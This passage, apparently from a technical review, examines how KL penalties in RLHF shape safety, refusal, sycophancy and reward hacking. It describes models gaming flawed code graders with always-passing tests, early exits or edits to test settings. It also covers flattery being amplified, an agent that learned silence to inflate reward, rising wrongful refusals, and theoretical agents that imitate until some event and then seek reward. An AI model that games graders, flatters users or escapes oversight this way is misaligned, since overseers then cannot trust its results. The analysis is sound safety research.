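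As a deliberately crude example, suppose 99% of training prompts are ordinary requests. The reference policy answers them 90% of the time, and the reward model scores an answer 1 point above a refusal. The other 1% are dangerous requests. The reference policy answers these 1% of the time, and the reward model correctly scores an answer 1 point below a refusal. If the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1 and the answer rate can be set separately for each kind of prompt, the best policy answers nearly all the ordinary requests and almost none of the dangerous ones.

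Now suppose training can only multiply the odds of answering by the same factor on every prompt. The factor that maximises the penalised reward is about 30. The policy then answers 23% of dangerous requests, even though refusing them would give a higher reward and a smaller penalty. The average KL divergence is only 0.09 nats. If dangerous requests made up 10% of the training prompts instead of 1%, the policy would answer 8% of them.

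Language models can tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones much better than this, so the figures don't predict how these models will behave. But they show that rarity does matter when behaviour spreads from one kind of prompt to another.

### Where in a reply safety training acts

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence that safety depends on a few tokens, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their pretrained base models. Using harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions, they measured the KL divergence between each pair of models' next-token probabilities at every token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

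The opening of a reply also had a large effect on the rest. The Llama chat model began 96% of its replies to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the pretrained Llama start with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful replies fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Because a pretrained model already tends to continue a refusal once one has begun, safety training can achieve a lot by changing only the opening, but training this shallow is fragile.

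These measurements show where the models differ, but they are not a breakdown of the KL penalty. The penalty is an average over replies the trained policy writes, and Qi and colleagues measured the models on harmful answers that the policy would rarely write.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation. Let $H_t$ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first $t$ tokens. The gradient of average harm, which tells training how to adjust the weights, can then be written as

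$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}]=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[(H_t-H_{t-1})\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

If the first few tokens determine whether the reply will be harmful, later tokens don't change the expected harm. $H_t-H_{t-1}$ is then zero at those later positions, so they receive no training signal. Young's result concerns the point where harm is determined, which may come after the start of the reply.

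The KL penalty reinforces this pattern. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each complete reply by $e^{r/\beta}$. If every continuation of an opening has the same score, this factor is the same for all of them and cancels, so the best policy continues from that opening exactly as the reference would. A shallow change is then optimal under the penalised objective, and longer training would not deepen it.

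Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They start from the claim that a pretrained model becomes confident about how to continue a refusal after the first few tokens. If it gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its next-token probabilities is smaller than a constant times $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. At 99% confidence, this bound is 0.14 times the constant. But the two Llama models they measured gave the next token a probability of only around 0.5 at later positions, where the bound is as large as the constant itself. The measurements support the idea that the model learns less from later tokens, but not the near-total loss of signal that the theorem describes. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early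 tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive gradients from many positions.

Safety training does not always act at the start of an output. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewarded the model if its decision matched the known nature of the conversation and a reply followed. The divergence between the trained model and the same model before training, both given the same instructions, was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded.

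The average share of safe replies across five benchmarks rose from 66% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 72% to 93% for Qwen3-8B. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests, measured on XSTest, also rose, from 8% to 20% for Llama and from 15% to 26% for Qwen. In an ablation, Ma and colleagues trained on only the tokens up to the decision, and the replies still became safer. A short stretch of text still controlled the outcome, but it came later than in Qi and colleagues' models.

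In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded reasoning models for assessing safety in their reasoning, keeping the reasoning and answer free of harmful content, making the two consistent, and offering useful alternatives. Because these rewards cover the whole reply, later tokens can still change the score, so by Young's argument they should continue to receive a training signal. Whether training mainly changes the first few tokens therefore depends on what the reward measures, and developers can't assume that those tokens are the ones to protect.

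### Divergence in contexts that training did not cover

A KL penalty applies only to the prompts used in training. A policy could have zero divergence from the reference model on all of them and still behave differently from it in another language or under a different system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation).

Latif and colleagues explain why training might produce such a policy. For a small change $u$ to the model's weights, the average KL divergence on the training prompts is approximately

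$$\tfrac12\,u^{\top}F\,u$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly each change to the weights affects the replies to those prompts. Some changes barely affect these replies and so add almost nothing to the KL penalty, however much they alter replies to other prompts.

Pinsker's inequality, used in the previous section, limits how far the rate of unsafe replies can move, but only in the context where the divergence was measured. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with a safety instruction in the system prompt, then tested it without that instruction. The training penalty covered only conversations with the instruction, so it set no limit on the rate of unsafe replies in conversations without it.

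One of their runs used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several replies to the same prompt, with a $\beta$ of 0.04. The logged KL divergence stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token. Replies averaged roughly 750 to 800 tokens, so the divergence over a whole reply could reach 1.5 nats. At that value, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the unsafe rate to 87 percentage points, compared with 3 points if the whole reply's divergence were 0.0019 nats. Even in the training context, then, the small logged value put little limit on how much the unsafe rate could change. It was also only a rough estimate, because the training code sampled replies with different settings from those it used to calculate the divergence.

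A small divergence does not guarantee safety, but the model did not become less safe in this run. With the safety instruction, the average reward on validation prompts rose from 0.85 at step 50 to 0.91 at step 150. Without it, the unsafe rate showed no detectable change, at 15.4% before training and 15.2% after. Other behaviour did seem to shift. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93% to 88%, and the model left 49 problems without a final answer, compared with at most 26 for the original. The fall in accuracy is of borderline statistical significance and comes from a single run, but it is consistent with the view that a small logged divergence does not rule out noticeable changes in other behaviour.

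A model's safety can depend on context even when its weights stay the same. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off and on. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe final answers from 32% to 41% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model, though the second difference was not quite statistically significant. A divergence measured in one mode would not have revealed the unsafe rate in the other.

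Developers can measure KL divergence in more contexts, but not in all of them. They can also penalise the distance between the old and new weights, which doesn't depend on the choice of prompts. Latif and colleagues tested this with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that earn more reward. Without the safety instruction, the unsafe rate was 13.8% for plain evolution strategies and 9.9% with the penalty. The runs were otherwise matched, but there was only one of each. A small distance in weights also doesn't guarantee safety, because nobody has measured how quickly the unsafe rate can change with that distance.

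### Penalties aimed at safety tokens

If a model's safety behaviour depends mostly on a few tokens, developers can constrain those tokens more strongly than the rest. Qi and colleagues chose the tokens by position, using a fine-tuning objective that restricts how much the first tokens of a reply can change. This suits models whose safety depends on how a reply opens, but it would miss a decision that comes after a long assessment.

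In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) choose tokens by their identity instead. They wanted to keep a model safe while fine-tuning it for a new task, even if the new data included some harmful examples. An ordinary KL constraint over all tokens let safety degrade when it was weak and stopped the model from learning the task when it was strong.

They compared a safety-trained model with its pretrained version on harmful prompts and listed the tokens whose probability safety training had raised most. The top ten included "cannot" and "assistant", but also "I", "can" and a comma. To test whether these tokens affected safety, they made the top 50 more probable in a pretrained Qwen model. The rate of harmful replies fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting 50 random tokens gave a rate of 35%. The test used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show whether the boosted model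 would still answer harmless ones.

Their method, PACT, penalises divergence only on the listed tokens, with more weight on those that safety training changed most. It uses KL in the opposite direction from RLHF. This direction heavily penalises a model for abandoning something the reference did, which is what protecting refusals requires. Across four model families and up to 10% harmful data, the rate of harmful replies was 6% to 9% on one benchmark and 14% to 30% on another, and task accuracy was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. PACT preserved much of the models' safety, but the failure rate on the second benchmark was still substantial. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how well the penalty would work when a reward model favours harmful replies.

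In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) use a similar list of 50 tokens to make a model safer, rather than to keep it as it was. They create a teacher by adding a "refusal direction" to the model's internal activations, then train the original model to match the teacher on those tokens alone. Training needs only 100 harmful prompts. The table compares the result with MoCAN, a method that treats safety as a constraint on the whole model. Each cell gives the average rate of harmful replies on seven benchmarks, then the average score on five tests of general ability.

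| Model | Before | SafeSteer | MoCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9%, 71.7 | 0.9%, 71.4 | 1.1%, 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6%, 68.9 | 1.5%, 69.2 | 4.9%, 68.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3%, 63.6 | 4.1%, 62.9 | 2.7%, 57.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8%, 63.6 | 3.5%, 63.2 | 3.6%, 62.7 |

SafeSteer clearly improved the Qwen models with almost no loss of general ability. On the smaller Llama model, MoCAN was safer but lost nearly six points of general ability. Neither method improved the larger Llama model much.

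The restricted penalty in SafeSteer is mathematically flawed because it sums over only the listed safety tokens, whereas a KL divergence is sure to be lowest when two distributions match only if the sum covers all tokens. If the teacher gives a listed token probability $q$ and the trained model gives it $p$, that token contributes $p\log(p/q)$, which is lowest at $p=q/e$. Taken literally, the formula pushes each safety token towards about 37% of the teacher's probability. That can still be a large increase from a low starting point, which may be why the method works. Adding one term for the combined probability of all other tokens would restore a true divergence.

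Other methods vary the penalty across all tokens. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) makes it stricter on important tokens, on the grounds that they dominate the implied reward and are the most exposed to over-optimisation. *Se-DPO* (2026) loosens it on tokens that receive more credit for the preference, so that the model can learn more there. Both aim to improve learning from preferences in general. If a token decides whether the model refuses, a stricter penalty protects an existing refusal, while a looser one makes it easier to correct bad behaviour.

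All token-based methods depend on finding the right tokens. This is relatively easy for refusals because they use recognisable phrases. But an agent that falsely reports that its code passed a test may use the same words as one that reports it truthfully.

### Stricter penalties on dangerous prompts

Developers can also make the penalty depend on the prompt. Latif and colleagues describe a method by Goel, Maji and Mazumder that varies the penalty's strength with the estimated safety risk. In the earlier table, if the reward model scores a harmful reply 1 point too high, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 reduces the share of harmful replies from 99.6% to 2.7%. Ordinary prompts can keep the weaker penalty, so the model can still learn more on them.

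Applying a stricter penalty to risky requests requires a reliable way of recognising them, and dangerous requests that look ordinary would still get the weak penalty. A strict penalty also limits improvement where the reward model is right. If the model correctly scores refusals 1 point higher than harmful replies, a $\beta$ of 1 lowers harmful replies only from 1% to 0.4%, while a $\beta$ of 0.1 almost eliminates them.

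Shared weights also limit the benefit of raising $\beta$ on dangerous requests. In the example where training could change only a general willingness to answer, the policy answered 23% of dangerous requests. Raising $\beta$ to 1 on those requests alone reduced this to 14%. Making dangerous requests 10% of the training data helped more, because it increased the weight of both the penalty and the correct reward.

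### Separate constraints on harm

A stricter KL penalty still measures change, not harm. *Safe RLHF* (2023) adds a separate measure of harm, called a cost, and keeps the usual KL penalty alongside it. Training maximises reward while holding average cost below a threshold. It does this with a multiplier, $\lambda$, that rises when the cost is too high and falls when it is low enough. For any given $\lambda$, the best policy is

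$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y))/\beta}$$

where $c$ is the cost. Suppose a harmful reply leads by 1 point of reward and has a cost of 1, while a refusal costs nothing. With $\lambda$ at 1, the lead disappears and harmful replies stay at 1%. With $\lambda$ at 2, the refusal leads by 1 point and harmful replies almost vanish. Severity now counts, because a more harmful reply can have a higher cost even if it is no further from the reference policy.

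*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty for exceeding the threshold. This removes the need to tune $\lambda$ during training, but the penalty must be large enough to outweigh any reward from harmful replies.

A limit on average cost can also miss rare harmful behaviour. If 1% of prompts are dangerous and each harmful reply has a cost of 1, a policy that replies harmfully to 99% of dangerous prompts has an average cost of 0.0099, which is within a limit of 0.01. Developers can avoid this by averaging cost over dangerous prompts alone, or by setting a separate limit for each type of harm. They still need a cost measure that detects harm in the trained policy's replies, and a learned cost model can fail to generalise just as a reward model can.

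## When the reference policy is itself the weak point

A KL penalty keeps a model close to its reference policy, which helps only if the reference policy behaves well. Ideally, developers would keep the model close to the conduct of careful people. They can't calculate how likely a careful person is to write a given reply, so they use a language model trained to imitate human writing instead. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this substitution can undo much of the penalty's protection, especially for very capable agents.

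### Close to the imitator, far from the person

With ordinary distances, two points that are both near a third point must be near each other. KL divergence has no such property (the triangle inequality), and Cohen and colleagues prove this with coins. Let $\tau$ be the policy of the trusted person, and suppose it is a coin that never lands heads. The imitator $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the trained policy $\pi$ are identical coins that land heads with probability $p$. Then

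$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=0,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\ln\frac{1}{1-p},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\infty$$

With $p$ at 1%, the middle figure is 0.01 nats, and it approaches zero as $p$ does. The policy exactly matches an almost perfect imitator, yet it is infinitely far from the person because it sometimes does things the person never does.

The last divergence is infinite only because the person's coin never lands heads. If it landed heads once in a million tosses, the divergence would be only 0.08 nats. The imitator's error would still matter once training favoured heads, because a policy that always lands heads would be 13.8 nats from the person but only 4.6 nats from the imitator.

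The general relation is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\tau(y)}\right]$$

The penalty controls only the first term on the right. The second term is large if the trained policy often writes text that is much more probable under the imitator than under the person. Ordinary imitation training does little to prevent this, because it minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is an average over what the person writes, and text the person hardly ever writes barely affects that average.

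### Why an ideal imitator leaves room for strange behaviour

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that a better imitator would not solve the problem, because even the best imitator that theorists know how to define has the same weakness.

A Bayesian imitator considers many hypotheses $\nu$ about how the person acts, and averages their predictions for the next action $a$ after a history $h$:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(a\mid h)$$

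The weight $w(\nu\mid h)$ rises when the hypothesis $\nu$ predicts the person's actions well. In the idealised version, Solomonoff induction, every computer program is a hypothesis, and a program $n$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-n}$, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

Suppose the imitator has seen thousands of an office assistant's emails, none written during a power cut. The emails fit the hypothesis that the assistant always answers normally, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that the assistant answers normally until the power fails and then sends only blank messages. The second hypothesis is a slightly longer program, so it has less weight, but no email so far counts against it.

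The theorem applies this reasoning to the pursuit of reward. Suppose an event $E$ happens for the first time. Then for any target below the maximum achievable reward, there is a policy that exceeds the target from that point on, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most $\Delta$ bits (a bit is 0.69 nats), where

$$\Delta=K(E)+K(U)+K(c)+d$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $U$ is the reward function, $c$ is a number that encodes the reward target, and $d$ is a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. The bound doesn't depend on how safely the person behaves or on how long the agent acts.

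The proof has three steps.

1. Take any program that predicts the person, and add an instruction to switch to pursuing reward once $E$ has happened. This adds at most $\Delta$ bits, so the altered program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight.
2. Until $E$ happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No amount of earlier data can change the ratio of their weights.
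3. Altered programs therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight when $E$ happens. The imitator gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times its probability under the reward-seeking policy, so the log ratio between them is at most $\Delta$ bits.

More training data helps only by covering more of the simple events, so that the events still unprecedented take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this description length grows extraordinarily slowly. Reaching a particular time step is itself an unprecedented event, and some very late steps, such as step $10^{100}$, have short descriptions. An agent could imitate the person until such a step without using any of its KL budget, then use all of it.

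If the extra code took 100 bytes, $\Delta$ would be 800 bits, or 555 nats. That is far above the 8 nats per response that Ziegler and colleagues used, so the theorem has little bearing on a single chatbot reply. But the 555 nats arise only once, so for an agent that produces a million tokens over its lifetime, they average less than 0.001 nats per token.

The theorem is about reward, and Cohen and colleagues connect it to harm by assuming that near-maximal reward is itself dangerous, for example because an agent could secure it only by seizing control of its own reward. If so, any budget above the bound is unsafe, because the highest-reward policy within it earns near-maximal reward. Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, but Cohen and colleagues defend it as a model of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, and cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise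 well because they approximate its preference for short programs. That is a reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't establish how much probability a real language model gives to such switches.

KL divergence still has an advantage over total variation distance (the largest change in the probability of any event). If developers capped total variation distance instead, the best policy would add probability only to reward-maximising actions, even with a perfect reference. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that anything impossible under the reference stays impossible.

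### The teacher that learned to say nothing

To look for the effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a base model then nearly state of the art, generated the student's lines and served as the teacher's reference policy. A small sentiment classifier scored each student reply between 0 and 1 for how positive it was, and the teacher received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

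They first tried the usual per-token penalty but could not find a strength that worked. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built the policy so that its divergence over a whole episode could not exceed a budget, which they raised gradually during training. They ran three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward.

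With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing back. An empty reply counts as neutral and gets a reward of 0.5. Silence raises the total reward because shorter exchanges let more of them fit in an episode. If a friendly exchange takes 32 tokens and gets 0.9, eight fit in an episode, for a total of 7.2. If a silent exchange takes 8 tokens, 32 fit, for a total of 16. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more rewards. With 10 nats, it could not change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used most of its budget moving towards silence and partly succeeded.

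In both cases, most of the divergence came from the first few replies. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so continuing the pattern adds almost no divergence. The proof of the theorem has the same structure, with a one-time increase in divergence when the policy switches to a simple pattern.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The first figure in each cell is the share of comparisons won by the agent named first.

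| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11% to 89% | 4% to 96% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15% to 85% | 29% to 71% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 18% to 82% | 14% to 86% |

The margins of error are about 2 to 5 percentage points. The judge was a single language model, now old, but the transcripts make its verdict easy to believe.

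Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Even so, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the episode came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track total divergence instead of divergence per token.

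The experiment supports only part of the theory, as the paper acknowledges. The agent exploited a simple behaviour, silence, to which the imitator gave some probability. But the theorem also relies on reward-seeking policies being simple *because* they seek reward, and silence is simple for other reasons. The paper describes the outcome as bad but not catastrophic, and both the base model and the training as too weak to produce the failure in the theorem.

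It is also unclear how much of the silence results from Mixtral being a poor imitator. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a pattern that occurs once in 22,000 conversations happen every time. Cohen and colleagues think real teachers fall silent like this less often than that, which would put the agent more than 10 nats from real conversations. They did not measure this, and web text contains blank templates and broken transcripts. By the earlier calculation, a 10-nat budget would let a one-in-a-million pattern become common even with a perfect imitator, so the silence may result as much from the loose budget as from Mixtral's errors.

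### Whether training finds the behaviour

Training can fail to reach a policy that is within the budget. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested how rare a behaviour can be before reinforcement learning fails to pick it up. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games played by a scripted Bayesian player. In these games, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works.

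The models became very good Bayesian imitators. If a lock is changed 5% of the time, the probability that it has been changed is 57% after the key fails twice, and the models then chose the hammer 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning made their choices more decisive. It raised their use of the hammer to 77% after two failures, when switching is the better bet, and lowered it from 22% to 10% after one failure, when it is not.

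But when the player in the training games switched in at most one in 232 of the relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and training made the hammer even rarer. GRPO can reinforce the hammer only if at least one of a group of attempts at the same problem uses it and wins. Runs had an even chance of learning the switch when the starting model was expected to produce about 35 such groups. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned with the original amount. These runs had no KL penalty, so the rarity of the behaviour alone had prevented learning.

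By that measure, a behaviour that appears once in 22,000 attempts would need roughly 770,000 attempts, which a large training run could reach. This is only a rough guide because the threshold varies with the training recipe. A behaviour 555 nats away would never turn up by chance. But a policy can approach some behaviours in stages, as the silent teacher could by leaving one more reply empty at a time. Learned behaviour can also spread. In one run, the hammer's share rose by 93 percentage points on a type of obstacle where the model had never tried it during training. Cohen and colleagues are mainly worried about agents that plan, which might work out a rewarding strategy without first finding it by chance.

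### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to replace the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) define in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It ranks hypotheses about the person by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. It then gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it:

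| | Answer | Decline | Send a blank message | Ask the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Hypothesis 2 | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| Hypothesis 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |

The lowest probabilities add up to less than 100% whenever the hypotheses differ, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do. The pessimistic imitator gives the blank message no probability because two of the hypotheses rule it out, whereas a Bayesian average would have given it some.

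This restores the guarantee that the missing triangle inequality takes away. If the true description of the person is among the hypotheses kept, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Every log ratio against the imitator is then at least as large as the one against the person, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{pess}})\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

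If the true description of the person is among the hypotheses the pessimistic imitator keeps, any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. Any policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator will then never do something the person would never do. The true description stays among the kept hypotheses with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times its starting weight.

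Requests for help also become rarer over time, since the expected sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. In a toy example with about half a million hypotheses, the imitator learned three clients' restaurant preferences and asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps. The proven limit is far weaker, with a factor of $\alpha^{-3}$, which is $10^{42}$ in this example.

Nobody can yet build such an imitator for language. It would have to weigh every plausible hypothesis about how people write, which is computationally infeasible, and the true hypothesis would have to be among them. Choosing $\alpha$ requires an estimate of the true hypothesis's starting weight, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda can offer no general guidance on how to make one. If $\alpha$ is too high, the guarantee may fail, while a very low value keeps more hypotheses and makes the imitator ask for help more often.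 An obvious approximation is to train several models and take their lowest probabilities. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a related method that developers can build now. It needs several models, of which at least $s$ are safe, though nobody has to know which ones. The algorithm draws a response from a random model, then accepts it with probability

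$$\frac{\text{average of its } s \text{ lowest probabilities under the models}}{\text{average of its probabilities under all the models}}$$

If the method rejects $R$ responses in a row, it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average chance across the $s$ safest models. In a test with three image generators, one of which hid a card number in its pictures, the method returned no tampered images for 30 prompts. It declined 37% of the prompts with $R=1$ and none with $R=4$.

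Kalai and colleagues use this only to choose outputs, but in principle it could also serve as a reference for reinforcement learning, because the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities never exceeds the average over the safe models. Its main weakness is that even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to any particular long text, so the method would often return no answer. It works better for short or tightly specified answers.

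Pessimism can also make an agent less useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that most earlier work on agents with a mentor, including Cohen's, focuses only on safety. It proves that an agent can both avoid irreversible mistakes and earn high reward, though the bound worsens exponentially with the dimension of the problem.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another replied that anyone able to extrapolate from past rewards to new situations could probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The first commenter answered that rewards extrapolate further, because people can recognise a cure for malaria as good even if they would never have thought of the steps towards it. Cohen and colleagues largely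 concede the point, and expect their approach to allow performance only moderately above human level.

### When the reference already flatters or cheats

Even a perfect imitator reproduces the faults of the people it imitates. Suppose the reference policy endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time. The odds rule for the best policy under the penalty gives these rates after training:

| Reward lead of the flattering reply | Flattery, $\beta=0.1$ | Flattery, $\beta=1$ |
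|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 29% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 13% |

If the reward model scores faulty and corrected responses equally, the trained policy keeps the reference policy's fault unchanged. Even if the reward model correctly scores the corrected responses higher, a strong KL penalty preserves most of the fault.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general formula. If the reference flatters at rate $p$, the change is

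$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its flattering and its corrective replies. They infer that a reference policy that almost never flatters leaves almost nothing to amplify. That is true only when optimisation is weak, as the earlier figures for rare harmful replies show.

Researchers tested how often reward models favour flattery, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-$n$ sampling then increased flattery on those questions and reduced it on the others. The researchers had instructed the model to agree or correct, so the replies they scored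 may differ from those it would write without that instruction.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing replies to stop flattery from rising. Where the reward model favours flattery, this keeps the rate at the reference policy's level, which is 20% in the example. Reducing it below that level requires a larger deduction, and either version needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction experimentally.

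*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a perfect reward model does not solve the problem either. Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, the reward model represents this exactly, and the reference policy suggests coffee 90% of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, the best policy suggests coffee 95% of the time, and no value of $\beta$ brings it below 90%. Replacing KL with other divergences of the same family doesn't remove the bias. Xiao and colleagues instead reward variety in the outputs, with no reference policy in the formula, so that the best policy matches people's proportions. Matching proportions is sensible for a choice of drinks, but not for flattery, because some people will always prefer it and the policy would keep producing it.

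Training can increase cheating even when the reward model scores cheating no higher than honest work. Suppose a coding model solves a task honestly 30% of the time, games the tests 5% of the time and otherwise fails, and any program that passes the tests earns 1 point. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training almost eliminates failures but keeps the 6-to-1 ratio of honest solutions to cheats, so cheating rises from 5% to 14%. On a harder task, where the model succeeds honestly only 0.1% of the time and still cheats 5% of the time, the best policy cheats in 98% of its attempts, yet diverges from the reference by only 3 nats. If developers then adopt that policy as the new reference, the penalty will discourage later training from moving away from the higher rate of cheating.

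## How KL penalties and their alternatives perform against reward hacking

A penalty can prevent reward hacking just by keeping the model from changing. To check for this, researchers need to compare the penalised model with the model before training and with one trained without the penalty. The penalty has worked if the penalised model rarely hacks and keeps most of the improvement seen without the penalty. If the model rarely hacks but does the task no better than before training, the penalty has only prevented learning.

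### Coding tasks with a grader that models can fool

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison by using GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on LeetCode programming problems with a flawed grader. The grader ran a test function that the model could define, and gave full reward if the function finished without an error. A function that tested nothing therefore earned as much as a correct solution. The table averages results over four system prompts and counts an answer as a hack if its solution is wrong and its test function always passes.

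| Training | Correct solutions | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 44.0% | 50% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| GRPO with a persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | under 0.1% |

The KL penalty, with a weight of 0.05, eliminated hacking but kept less than a fifth of the gain in accuracy. Under every system prompt, accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. The penalty seems to have mostly prevented learning, but the size of the loss is uncertain because accuracy varied by up to 6 points between repeated runs, more than the whole gain of 4.5 points.

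Training without a penalty did not make the model worse at programming. With the system prompt used in training, it solved 45% of the problems and hacked another 50%, so it hacked nearly every problem it failed to solve. Because the hacks replaced ordinary failures, a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed them.

The persona-preserving penalty in the last row is also a KL penalty with the same weight, but it applies to different conversations. Zhao and colleagues trained the model under a system prompt that cast it as a programmer, and penalised divergence only in conversations with no system prompt. They argue that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Protecting this persona should then discourage hacking everywhere, while still letting the model learn under the training prompt.

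Hacking almost vanished even under the programmer prompt, where the penalty did not apply directly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model tried the hack less often, so reinforcement learning had fewer chances to reinforce it. The result comes from one model and one loophole. When Zhao and colleagues instead used explicit examples to teach the model to hack, a similar penalty only confined the behaviour largely to the training prompt. The hacking rate under that prompt was 69% without the penalty and 74% with it, while the rate under other prompts fell from 70% to 11%. A penalty that confines a fault to one context could make it harder to find, because tests in other contexts would rarely reveal it.

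### Hacking despite the penalty

Weaker penalties often fail to stop hacking at all. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on competitive programming problems for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. A program could fool the grader in three ways: by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting with a success code before the tests finished, or changing the settings of the testing software. In the main experiment, the system prompt described these hacks and told the model not to use them.

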